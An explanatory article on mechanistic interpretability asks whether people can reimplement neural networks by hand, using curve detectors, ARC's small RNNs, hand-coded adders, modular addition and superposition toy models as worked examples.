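# Why superposition and distributed computation limit hand-written reimplementations of neural networks

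## What is the hand-writing test, and what would it take to pass it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. These are set by a training procedure, not a programmer. The procedure starts from random values and gradually adjusts them until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The finished network may work better than anything a person could have programmed, but it comes with no explanation of how it works. Chris Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the weights to a compiled program, the unreadable instructions that a computer runs, except that nobody wrote the source code. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover something like that source code from the weights.

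The hand-writing test is a proposed way to check a researcher's claim to understand part of how a neural network works, since an explanation in words or diagrams can sound right and still be wrong. The researcher sets the weights of a blank network by hand, using only that understanding and no training, and sees whether the result behaves like the original. Researchers have passed the test for a few small circuits and some tiny models, but not for anything close to the size of a modern language model.

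### The parts of a network

A neuron in such a network takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

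Here is a whole network, small enough to check with a pencil. It takes two non-negative numbers, a and b, and all its biases are zero:

- p = ReLU(1·a + 0·b)
- q = ReLU(−1·a + 1·b)
- output = 1·p + 1·q

The network returns the larger of its two inputs. With a = 2 and b = 5, p is 2, q is 3 and the output is 5. With a = 6 and b = 1, p is 6, the ReLU turns the −5 inside q into 0, and the output is 6. There is a reason for each of the six weights: p passes a along, q is the amount by which b exceeds a, and adding that amount to a gives b when b is larger.

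A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a stack of layers like this one, usually with far more neurons in each. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so one neuron can detect its pattern anywhere. Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP layers calculate at each position separately. As Olah points out, the shared stream creates implicit weights between neurons in distant layers, because every later layer can read what an early layer adds. Anyone writing a transformer by hand therefore has to consider connections between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

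Training also needs a score to improve. For models that predict a word or a category, this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over many examples. A lower loss is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and at 0.9 the loss drops to about 0.11.

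*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the founding essay of this line of research, supplies two more terms. It describes a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and models it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In his later talk, Olah said that he had no very compelling general definition of a feature, only clear examples and toy problems in which the answer is known in advance. This matters for the test because a person who writes weights has to decide what each neuron is for before choosing their values.

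### The demand, and why it appeals

The hand-writing test appears in *Zoom In* as the last of seven arguments that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. The other six examine the trained network, including which images excite a neuron most, how it responds to drawn curves, how its responses shift as the picture rotates, which weights lead into it, and which later neurons use it. For the seventh, Olah and colleagues describe a "cleanroom reimplementation" with every weight set by hand. The term comes from software engineering, where programmers write a clean-room copy from a description of what a program does, without consulting its code.

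The test is appealing because weights must be exact. The sentence "this neuron detects curves by combining lines" may be true, but it leaves open which lines, how far apart they are, how strongly each one counts and what should keep the neuron from activating. Someone writing the weights by hand has to answer all of these questions, and the network will not work if the answers are wrong. Even for the six-weight network above, "it returns the larger number" is a correct description that does not determine any of the weights.

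The test is convincing because it bans training. Training can produce a second network that imitates the first to any desired accuracy, and the person who ran the training may understand the second no better than the first. If a person chooses the weights using only their understanding, any success must come from that understanding or from luck, and luck is implausible with more than a handful of weights.

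In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called hand-writing weights "a very high standard for understanding systems". Failing the test proves little, because a researcher may know what a circuit contributes, and correctly predict what happens when someone removes it, without being able to supply every weight in it. Passing is informative, but how informative depends on what "behaves like the original" means and how hard anyone has looked for differences.

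### Ten curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories. Ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b fire when a curved line or boundary crosses their patch of the image. Each responds most strongly to curves in a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, spent months studying these neurons after estimating that the job would take a week. They drew artificial curves of many radii and orientations and recorded how the neurons responded. The responses depended much more on orientation than on radius, and changes in brightness, colour or texture had little effect.

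The weights show how the network detects curves. A full curve detector gets most of its input from smaller, cruder curve detectors and from line detectors in the layer before. *Zoom In* shows the weights between one early curve detector and one full detector of the same orientation as a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position. The large positive weights lie along an arc with the same shape as the curve that the later neuron detects. So the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve with the right tilt at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they lower the total. When the early and full detectors differ only slightly in orientation, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the two orientations agree better. Earlier layers combine simpler features in the same way,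 with edge filters feeding line detectors and line detectors feeding the first small curve detectors.

Even this reading simplifies the network. In InceptionV1, the signal between the two curve layers passes through a narrow intermediate layer. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together to get one grid, and they note that this ignores a ReLU in the middle.

Olah used this understanding to write a new network, which Cammarata expanded for publication in Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), *Curve Circuits*. The paper calls it an "artificial artificial neural network". According to an earlier talk, Olah (2020), *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the reimplementation covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to the curve detectors. A small Python program filled in the weights by turning written rules, such as "positive along the arc, negative for the opposite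 orientation", into numbers, so nobody typed them in one at a time. A short program that generates many working weights is good evidence that the weights contain a simple idea and that the programmer has found it.

To check the copy, the researchers showed both networks synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations and compared how strongly the curve neurons fired. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across that range, but lack their robustness to colours and textures. Finding curves in fur, in shadow or against a patterned wall is much of what makes the natural neurons impressive, and *Curve Detectors* describes curve detection across varied natural images as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. Clean drawn curves are far easier to detect, and a programmer who had never seen InceptionV1 might write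 something that responds to them.

Other things had to stay out because nobody understood them. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights of unknown function leading into the curve detectors, and a person who writes from understanding alone cannot include those on purpose. The natural neurons also respond a little more when short lines stand perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations, including the spokes of wheels, the detection of fur and a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit, but does not settle on one. The same neurons are fragile, and barely visible changes in a drawn curve can move the activation by several standard deviations. A faithful copy should have the comb effect and the fragility if they belong to the mechanism. If they are accidents of training, a copy without them might even be the better expression of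 the idea. The hand-writing test as stated does not specify which differences count, so anyone who runs it has to state them beforehand.

The term "clean room" applies only loosely here. In software, the people who write a clean-room copy have never seen the original. The person who wrote this copy had, by the article's own credits, first worked out how curve neurons arise from lines and edges. He set the weights without looking at the original ones, but he had already studied them at length. That is not a fault, since the understanding was supposed to come from studying the weights, but it means the exercise tested one expert's understanding. It leaves open whether a stranger could build the same network from the published explanation.

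### Same outputs, different insides

"Behaves like the original" can mean two things. A rewritten network achieves a behavioural match if it gives the same outputs as the original, whatever happens inside it. It achieves a mechanism match if it also passes through the same intermediate steps, so that corresponding interventions on the two networks have corresponding effects. The small network from above and a rival are enough to separate them:

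- Network A: output = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a)
- Network B: output = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b)

Both networks return the larger number for every pair of non-negative inputs, so no test on such pairs can tell them apart. But when a = 2 and b = 5, forcing the second neuron to zero makes network A return 2, while network B still returns 5. Forcing the first neuron to zero instead makes A return 3 and B return 0. No way of pairing A's neurons with B's makes these effects match. Someone who studied A and then wrote B would therefore have got A's workings wrong, even though B reproduces A's behaviour on all these inputs.

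The difference also matters in practice. Neither network was meant for negative inputs. When a = −4 and b = −1, the right answer is −1, but network A returns 3 and network B returns 0. A copy that uses the original's mechanism can be expected to fail where the original fails. If a copy only matches the original's behaviour, we can't assume that the match extends beyond the inputs somebody has tried, and the untried inputs are usually why we want to understand a network.

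*Zoom In* contains the stricter idea, though not as part of the hand-writing argument. It holds that claims about circuits are falsifiable because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. Olah gives an example from the same classifier: when the researchers dropped a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that face right. A mechanism match requires running this kind of experiment on the original and the copy side by side.

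The comparison over radii and orientations is evidence that the hand-written curve network approximately matches InceptionV1's behaviour. Its design also supports a mechanism match, because it follows the same route from edges through lines and early curves to full curves, with excitation and inhibition arranged as in InceptionV1. A classical curve-tracing program with similar responses would have no counterpart to the early curve detectors, so there would be no corresponding part to intervene on. One direct check would be to silence all the early detectors of one orientation in both networks and see whether the later neurons lose the same part of their response.

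Whether a copy matches the behaviour or the mechanism also depends on where one draws the boundary. The activations of the ten neurons are the curve circuit's output, so a copy that reproduces them matches the circuit's behaviour. In the classifier as a whole, those activations are an intermediate step towards a label such as "teapot", so the same copy matches a piece of the mechanism. To pass the test for an entire network, a copy would have to reproduce every such piece closely enough that errors do not build up from layer to layer.

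### Why curves were a favourable case

The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases together). In his 80,000 Hours interview, Olah gave that as the size of the largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood. The job was possible because the parameters are closely related to one another, and nobody could keep 50,000 unrelated numbers in mind.

The ten detectors are rotated copies of one another, and the weights rotate along with them. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls this equivariance, after the mathematical term for a function f that satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x). Here x is the image around a point, g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn, and f gives the activations of the ten neurons. Rotating the image by one step roughly shifts each activation to the next neuron. The weight between two neurons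 therefore depends only on their relative orientation.

In that article's example, four early curve detectors at right angles to one another feed four later ones. This gives sixteen pairs, each with a grid of 25 weights, for a total of 400 numbers. If only relative orientation matters, four grids, or 100 numbers, are enough, because the other twelve are rotated copies. One sentence then covers most of what the four grids contain: early detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. The real circuit is less regular. Olah and colleagues say they chose these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and *Curve Detectors* shows gaps in the range of orientations. A separate group of neurons that respond to two curves at once helps fill those gaps.

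This regularity is probably not an accident. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, then some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the parameters are identifiable, meaning roughly that the function fixes the weights up to harmless changes such as renumbering the neurons. On this account, symmetry in the task tends to reappear as symmetry in the weights. The theorem fits InceptionV1 only loosely, because photographs have a right way up, and in the network's middle layers rotated families give way to left-right mirrored pairs. But it suggests that a hand-writer can hope for this kind of help where the task is symmetric, as it is for small pieces of curve, which occur at every angle. It is much less clear what the equivalent of a rotation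 would be for the facts and idioms that a language model has to store.

The circuit was also small and close to the input. A curve detector lies only a few layers deep, so the researchers could follow every path back to the pixels, and two numbers, radius and orientation, describe most of the stimuli worth trying. Early vision was also the best-understood part of the network. In his talk, Olah said that in 2020 he and his colleagues understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. He also said that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

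The most important condition may be that each of these neurons stood mainly for one thing, as *Curve Detectors* argues. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the neurons, without seeing its activations, and nearly all the strong activations came from curves. But weak activations are far more common, and when each image was weighted by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55%. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, and a closer look at some of the supposedly curveless images did reveal faint curves missed in the first sort. It concludes that any second function would have to be rare. That seems fair on the evidence, though given the 55% figure, "one feature per neuron" was an approximation even here. It held well enough for the person writing the copy to give each artificial neuron a single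 job and choose its weights to suit it.

This does not hold elsewhere in the same classifier. One later neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah reports that features share neurons much more in transformers than in vision models. Size adds to the difficulty. At the time of the 2021 interview, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a million times as many as the curve circuit. How much of the hand-writing test still applies when there are many mechanisms, no symmetry ties their weights together, and a neuron has no single function for a person to write down?

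## How far has hand-writing got in small networks?

The hand-writing test is most likely to succeed in networks small enough for a person to look at every weight. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

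### Ten parameters, then thirty-two

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 4, 9, 6, the right answer is "third". They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one number at a time and update a list of activations, called the hidden state, after each number. If h is the hidden state and x the newest number, the update is:

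- new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

Here W is a square table of weights from the hidden neurons to themselves, and u is a list of weights from the input. After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden state into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. There are no biases, so a network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters.

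The smallest case in ARC's walkthrough has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, which makes ten parameters. With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The trained network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC first rescaled its neurons, which changes the weights without changing what the network computes, and found a clear pattern of signs and sizes. From that pattern ARC wrote a new network in which every weight is 1 or −1. If we call the two neurons p and q, it works like this:

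- new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)
- new q = ReLU(p − q − x)
- score for the first position = p − q
- score for the second position = q − p

Both neurons start at zero. After the first number, p − q equals that number. After the second, p − q equals the second number minus the first, so the first position gets the higher score exactly when the first number is smaller, and the network is always correct. For example, with 3 and then 5, p ends at 2 and q ends at 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly outputs "first".

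The trained network works the same way, but with less tidy numbers. The difference between its two scores is always a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second, but the two multipliers change as different ReLUs switch on and off. For some inputs the multipliers can be quite unequal without causing a mistake, but for others they have to match, and training only brought them to within about one part in 2,000. ARC calculated the error rate from this mismatch, and the result was very close to the measured rate. In this case the hand-built network is better than the original and also explains it, because its weights lie inside the ranges that ARC found for the trained weights and the remaining difference accounts for the errors.

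The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons and reads three numbers. It scores 98.5%, and ARC's hand-built version scores 99.99%. ARC had analysed the ten-parameter network by going through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with sequence length. For the larger network, ARC shortened the work using approximate symmetries in the weights, much as rotation had helped with the curve detectors. The researchers are less certain that this result amounts to full understanding.

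### Leave-one-out maximums

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and scores 95.3%. Most of its neurons are densely connected, but ARC found five with only a few strong connections and worked out what they do. The explanation starts with neurons 2 and 4. If we round their weights to whole numbers, they follow these rules, where everything on the right is a value from the previous step except x, the newest number:

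- neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

This is the six-weight network for finding the larger of two numbers, run in a loop. The sum of the two neurons is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. At each step, neuron 2 stores the old maximum and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, so their sum becomes the new maximum. Neuron 2 always lags one step behind, which means that it contains the maximum with the newest number left out. Three other neurons make use of that delay:

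- neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)
- neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)
- neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x)

Neuron 7 gives the distance from the newest number up to the overall maximum. Neuron 6 gives the distance up to the maximum of everything except the previous number. Neuron 1 goes one step further back and leaves out the number before that. It can do this because neuron 6 minus neuron 7 is the change in the maximum when one number is left out. Adding that change to the full maximum gives the maximum without that number. ARC calls these features leave-one-out maximums. Here is what the rounded weights produce for the sequence 2, 7, 5, 3:

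| Newest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is at 4, so the overall maximum is 3 + 4 = 7. Neuron 1 leaves out the 7 and is at 2, so the largest of the other numbers is 3 + 2 = 5. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. A full set of leave-one-out maximums therefore gives the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest.

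ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that forms all ten leave-one-out maximums and uses them to score 99%. It needs 22 hidden neurons, or 726 weights by the formula above, compared with 432 in the original. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one. ARC also worked with rounded weights and did not account for the rounding error, which matters more for the more complicated neurons.

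The hand-written network's score of 99%, against 95.3% for the trained network, is evidence against even a behavioural match. The trained network is wrong on about one sequence in 21, and a faithful copy would be wrong on the same sequences. A network that scores 99% must disagree with the original on at least 3.7% of sequences. ARC's researchers learned how to solve the task, partly by studying the trained network, and wrote a better solution. They did not find out why the trained network fails on particular sequences, or what most of its neurons contribute when it succeeds.

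### Predicting the score from the weights

ARC uses a different standard that also covers the failures. It requires a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy derived from the weights without running the network on examples. This estimate is compared with ordinary sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the right answers. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random sequences typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should come at least as close with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC proposes adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the estimates' squared error over the altered networks.

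For the ten-parameter network, a handful of calculations estimated accuracy as well as tens of thousands of samples would have. For the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC says that matching it for the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough.

ARC also has a harder criterion for full understanding, called surprise accounting. Every check that could have come out differently adds surprise, measured in bits, and a yes-or-no check adds one bit. For the ten-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the multipliers where they may differ adds 4, and confirming that they nearly match in the two remaining cases adds about 22, for a total of about 40. ARC considers this plausibly equal to the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that checks an exponentially growing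 list of cases would add far more bits than the weights contain, so ARC would not accept it as full understanding even if every check succeeded.

This standard covers something the 22-neuron network misses, since someone who knew only about leave-one-out maximums could not arrive at 95.3%. But meeting it would not necessarily bring anyone closer to writing the network by hand, because a computer could produce an excellent estimate by a calculation that no person can follow. ARC accepts this, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

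ARC published the 432-parameter network as an open challenge, and readers made some progress in the comments on its post. One reader described four of the neurons as combinations of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, though closer to 95% in some subsets. According to another comment, disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the densely connected neurons are not redundant. The commenter also reported that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero. The mistakes must therefore come from the other eight numbers, which shouldn't affect the answer.

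Martin Keane then worked on how the network reads out its answer. In his description, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the angle it has reached determines the position. A smaller correction, which uses the same few directions of the hidden state as the spiral, distinguishes cases where the largest number came first from cases where the second-largest did. ARC asked whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy. Keane's next analysis found a separate, simple linear formula for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. This was progress, but it didn't provide that estimate.

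ARC has been working on an easier problem, predicting the average output of networks whose weights are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method depends on the weights being random, and training removes that randomness. When ARC announced a public contest to improve the method, it described the same problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

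### Adders with no original

Other people have written small networks by hand without trying to copy an existing one. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It grew out of an experiment in which he asked two AI coding agents to train such a transformer. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 test sums right and produce each answer one token at a time. The code that runs the network must be generic, so that the network carries the digits instead of ordinary Python code.

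The contest has one category for networks trained with any general-purpose method and another for networks whose weights contestants set themselves. In a version of the repository from mid-April 2026, the hand-coded record was 10 parameters and the trained record was 62, both with 100% accuracy. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) claims a trained adder with 57 parameters, although the repository listed Zarechnev's entry at 67.

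These totals depend a lot on what counts as a parameter. Under the rules, a weight that appears in several places counts once, and fixed positional encodings, the numbers that tell a transformer where each token stands, count as zero. *MicroAdder* uses one table of ten weights for three jobs. Its count also leaves out six numbers that are frozen at zero and four that define the digit positions. An earlier version learned those four and counted them. The network still needs them, but they are now fixed as part of the design. Zarechnev and Claude put the smallest hand-coded adders at 36 to 40 parameters and conclude that training needs about 1.4 times as many. Comparing their 57 parameters with the 10-parameter record instead gives a ratio of 5.7, so neither ratio is a fixed property of addition.

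One hand-coded entry, with 36 parameters, uses attention to weight digits by powers of ten, as decimal notation does. An attention layer weights each earlier token by e raised to some score. This entry uses a scheme called ALiBi, which lowers the score by a fixed amount for each step of distance. Setting that amount to the natural logarithm of 10 divides the weight by ten with each step back.

A network like this proves that a transformer of a certain shape can represent addition. Papailiopoulos describes the hand-coded category as a proof by construction, which holds whether or not training would ever find the same weights. The hand-writing test doesn't apply to such a network, because there is no original for it to match. We also learn little from it about trained adders, which can differ in how they add. When Zarechnev and Claude shrank their network from 67 parameters to 57 by making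 it reuse weights, it arrived at what they call a qualitatively different solution. Both versions add perfectly, but the older one strongly amplified one dimension of its residual stream and the new one amplified another.

### One task, several algorithms

The same thing can happen when someone writes the solution first and trains a network afterwards. MadHatter's post *Teaser* describes setting transformer weights by hand for toy language tasks, such as translating about 150 English sentences into French. A commenter replied that they had hand-written a network to choose the best move in a simple grid world, and that gradient descent had later learned a very different algorithm for the same task. Part of the reason was that the commenter only needed the best move to score highest, so the hand-written network often gave different moves almost equal scores. Wider gaps would have lowered the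 training loss without changing which move won.

The best-known example is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that does this in their 2023 paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The fixed number was 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding their angles. If a number a sits at angle wa, the sum can be found from identities such as:

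- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network does this for several values of w at once, and the combined results identify the right answer. For a while this was one of the most complete explanations anyone had of a trained network. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* described both this algorithm and a different one that Zhong, Liu and colleagues had found in networks with the same task. The second algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint's direction from the centre depends on a + b, so it contains the answer. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b and is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides. The network then has to rely on circles with other values of w, where the same two numbers are closer together.

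The clock and pizza algorithms can both give the right remainder every time, so a hand-written clock network could give the same answers as a trained pizza network without computing them the same way. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the trained network's confidence changes with a − b.

### From a trained network to a program

One way to avoid writing a rival solution is to translate the trained network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) automates this for small RNNs with a method called MIPS. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that reaches perfect test accuracy, then rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. Next, it collects the hidden states that occur when the network runs and checks whether they form clusters that could represent bits or integers. If they do, MIPS reduces the network to lookup tables, searches for short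 formulas that reproduce them, and outputs a Python program.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the network's hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS represents as two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. It then writes a program that uses the school method of addition in base two. This comes closer to the hand-writing test than the contest adders do, because there is an original network to explain and the program's variables correspond to its hidden states. Changing the carry in the program should have the same effect as moving the network from one cluster to another. However, the program doesn't match the network's individual weights, and it is written by a computer rather than by hand.

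MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks that Michaud and colleagues set. The conditions were favourable, since they had dropped every task on which training failed to reach 100% accuracy, and 16 of those left needed only one hidden dimension. MIPS failed on balanced parentheses and on addition modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, though it solved addition modulo 3. It also failed to extract a program for finding the largest number seen so far, a calculation that ARC could read from two neurons. Michaud and colleagues mainly blame noise in the hidden states, which sometimes puts a few wrong entries into the lookup tables, and the fact that networks sometimes store information in continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

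A successful translation of a network into a program can still be unreadable. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplifying step produced a program with starting values such as 198 and 483 and update rules such as −b + c + 190. With that step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are correct, but someone who had only the first would probably not be able to tell from it what the network does.

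### Written by a person, still hard to read

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked people to work out what it did. Someone had designed the network by hand. Every weight was a whole number, and the output was 0 for almost any input text. A university student named Alex solved it, and Jane Street's account of his work shows that designing a network by hand can do little to make it easier for others to understand.

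The last two layers were easy. They compare a 16-byte number v with a fixed number x, one byte at a time, by calculating:

- ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this gives 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. The final neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it fires only if every byte matches. But about 2,500 layers of weights came before that, and Alex could not follow them. He merged redundant neurons, reducing roughly 2 million to 75,000, and tried automatic solvers, which got stuck. He then considered what a puzzle designer would have hidden there, and guessed that it was a function that is very hard to run backwards, such as a hash function, which scrambles a text into a number. The layer widths fitted this guess because they went through the same pattern 32 times, as if the network repeated one computation in 32 blocks. He compared the network's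 internal values with those of several common hash functions, and md5 matched. Only then could he label neurons with the steps of md5.

This network is not typical, because Jane Street wanted a difficult puzzle and chose a function that is hard to reverse. Still, it lacks most of the things that people blame for making trained networks hard to understand. Its weights are exact, nothing in it is an accident of training, and its designer had a complete explanation of how it works.

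Even that explanation was incomplete. Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and spent two days tracing the fault to the first seven layers, which didn't split the input's length into bytes correctly. He suspected the fault was a deliberate clue, but when he wrote to Jane Street, he learned it was an unintended bug. The designer had set every weight by hand and still didn't know how the network would behave on longer inputs. Alex could find the fault because he had a correct version of md5 to compare against, and because many groups of neurons each corresponded to one variable in md5. Nobody has found matching variables for most of the densely connected neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network.

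## Can features and computations that share neurons be written by hand?

Each curve detector had one main function, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input. One neuron in the same classifier, for example, responds to both cats and cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models, though newer evidence suggests they may be more common. Whether shared neurons rule out a hand-written reimplementation depends on why they are shared and how much the writer already knows about the features.

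### Rotation and superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, f and g. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own neuron. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees:

- neuron 1 = 0.71·f − 0.71·g
- neuron 2 = 0.71·f + 0.71·g

Both neurons are now polysemantic, but no information is lost. Adding the two neurons and multiplying by 0.71 gives f, and subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 and multiplying by 0.71 gives g. This works for any values of f and g because their directions are still at right angles. Someone writing the network by hand can plan it with one feature per neuron and rotate it at the end.

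In some parts of a network, the rotation makes no difference. The residual stream of a transformer has no activation function, so you can transform its numbers in any reversible way, undo the transformation in the next set of weights, and get exactly the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with a single number there. The rotation does matter in a layer with ReLUs, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation changes which values it sets to zero.

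A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. But as the post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains, polysemantic neurons can also occur because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

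### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a very small model. If f is a list of feature values and W is a table with one column of weights per feature, the model is:

- h = W·f
- readout = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

The list h has fewer entries than f. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives how far h points in each of those directions. The bias b can shift the result up or down.

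Take three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, and set the bias to zero. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −0.5. Each readout is therefore the feature's own value minus half the sum of the other two:

| Feature values | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
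| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The false signals in the middle column are interference. When only one feature is active, they are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the readout is exact. When two features are active at size 1, each reads as 0.5. If one is half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as 0. When three equally strong features are active, all three read as 0.

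This trade-off is worthwhile if the features are sparse, meaning that each one is rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one feature is active, at least one of the other two is also active only about 2% of the time. If each is active half the time, that rises to 75%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in trained models. With 20 features and five dimensions, their model represented only the five most important features when all features were usually active. When the features were sparser, it represented more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the final ReLU never represented more than five.

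With more features, some overlaps become positive and the ReLU alone can't remove them. Five evenly spaced directions in two dimensions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature of size 1 gives each of its two neighbours a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 reduces those readings to zero, but it also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69.

All of this is easy to write by hand. The three-feature model needs six numbers, and spacing the directions evenly determines them up to a rotation. The model looks confusing only when examined one neuron at a time. If the first feature points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron gets 1 from the first feature and −0.5 from each of the others. Forcing it to zero erases the first feature and reduces the other two to three quarters of their size. Rotating all three directions together would change the numbers in every neuron but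 leave the readouts identical, so a copy can match the original on every feature even when none of its neurons match.

### Calculating with shared neurons

A network also has to calculate new features from the ones it stores. It does this in superposition when each neuron helps calculate many new features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for the logical operation AND, which returns 1 if two on-or-off features are both active and 0 otherwise.

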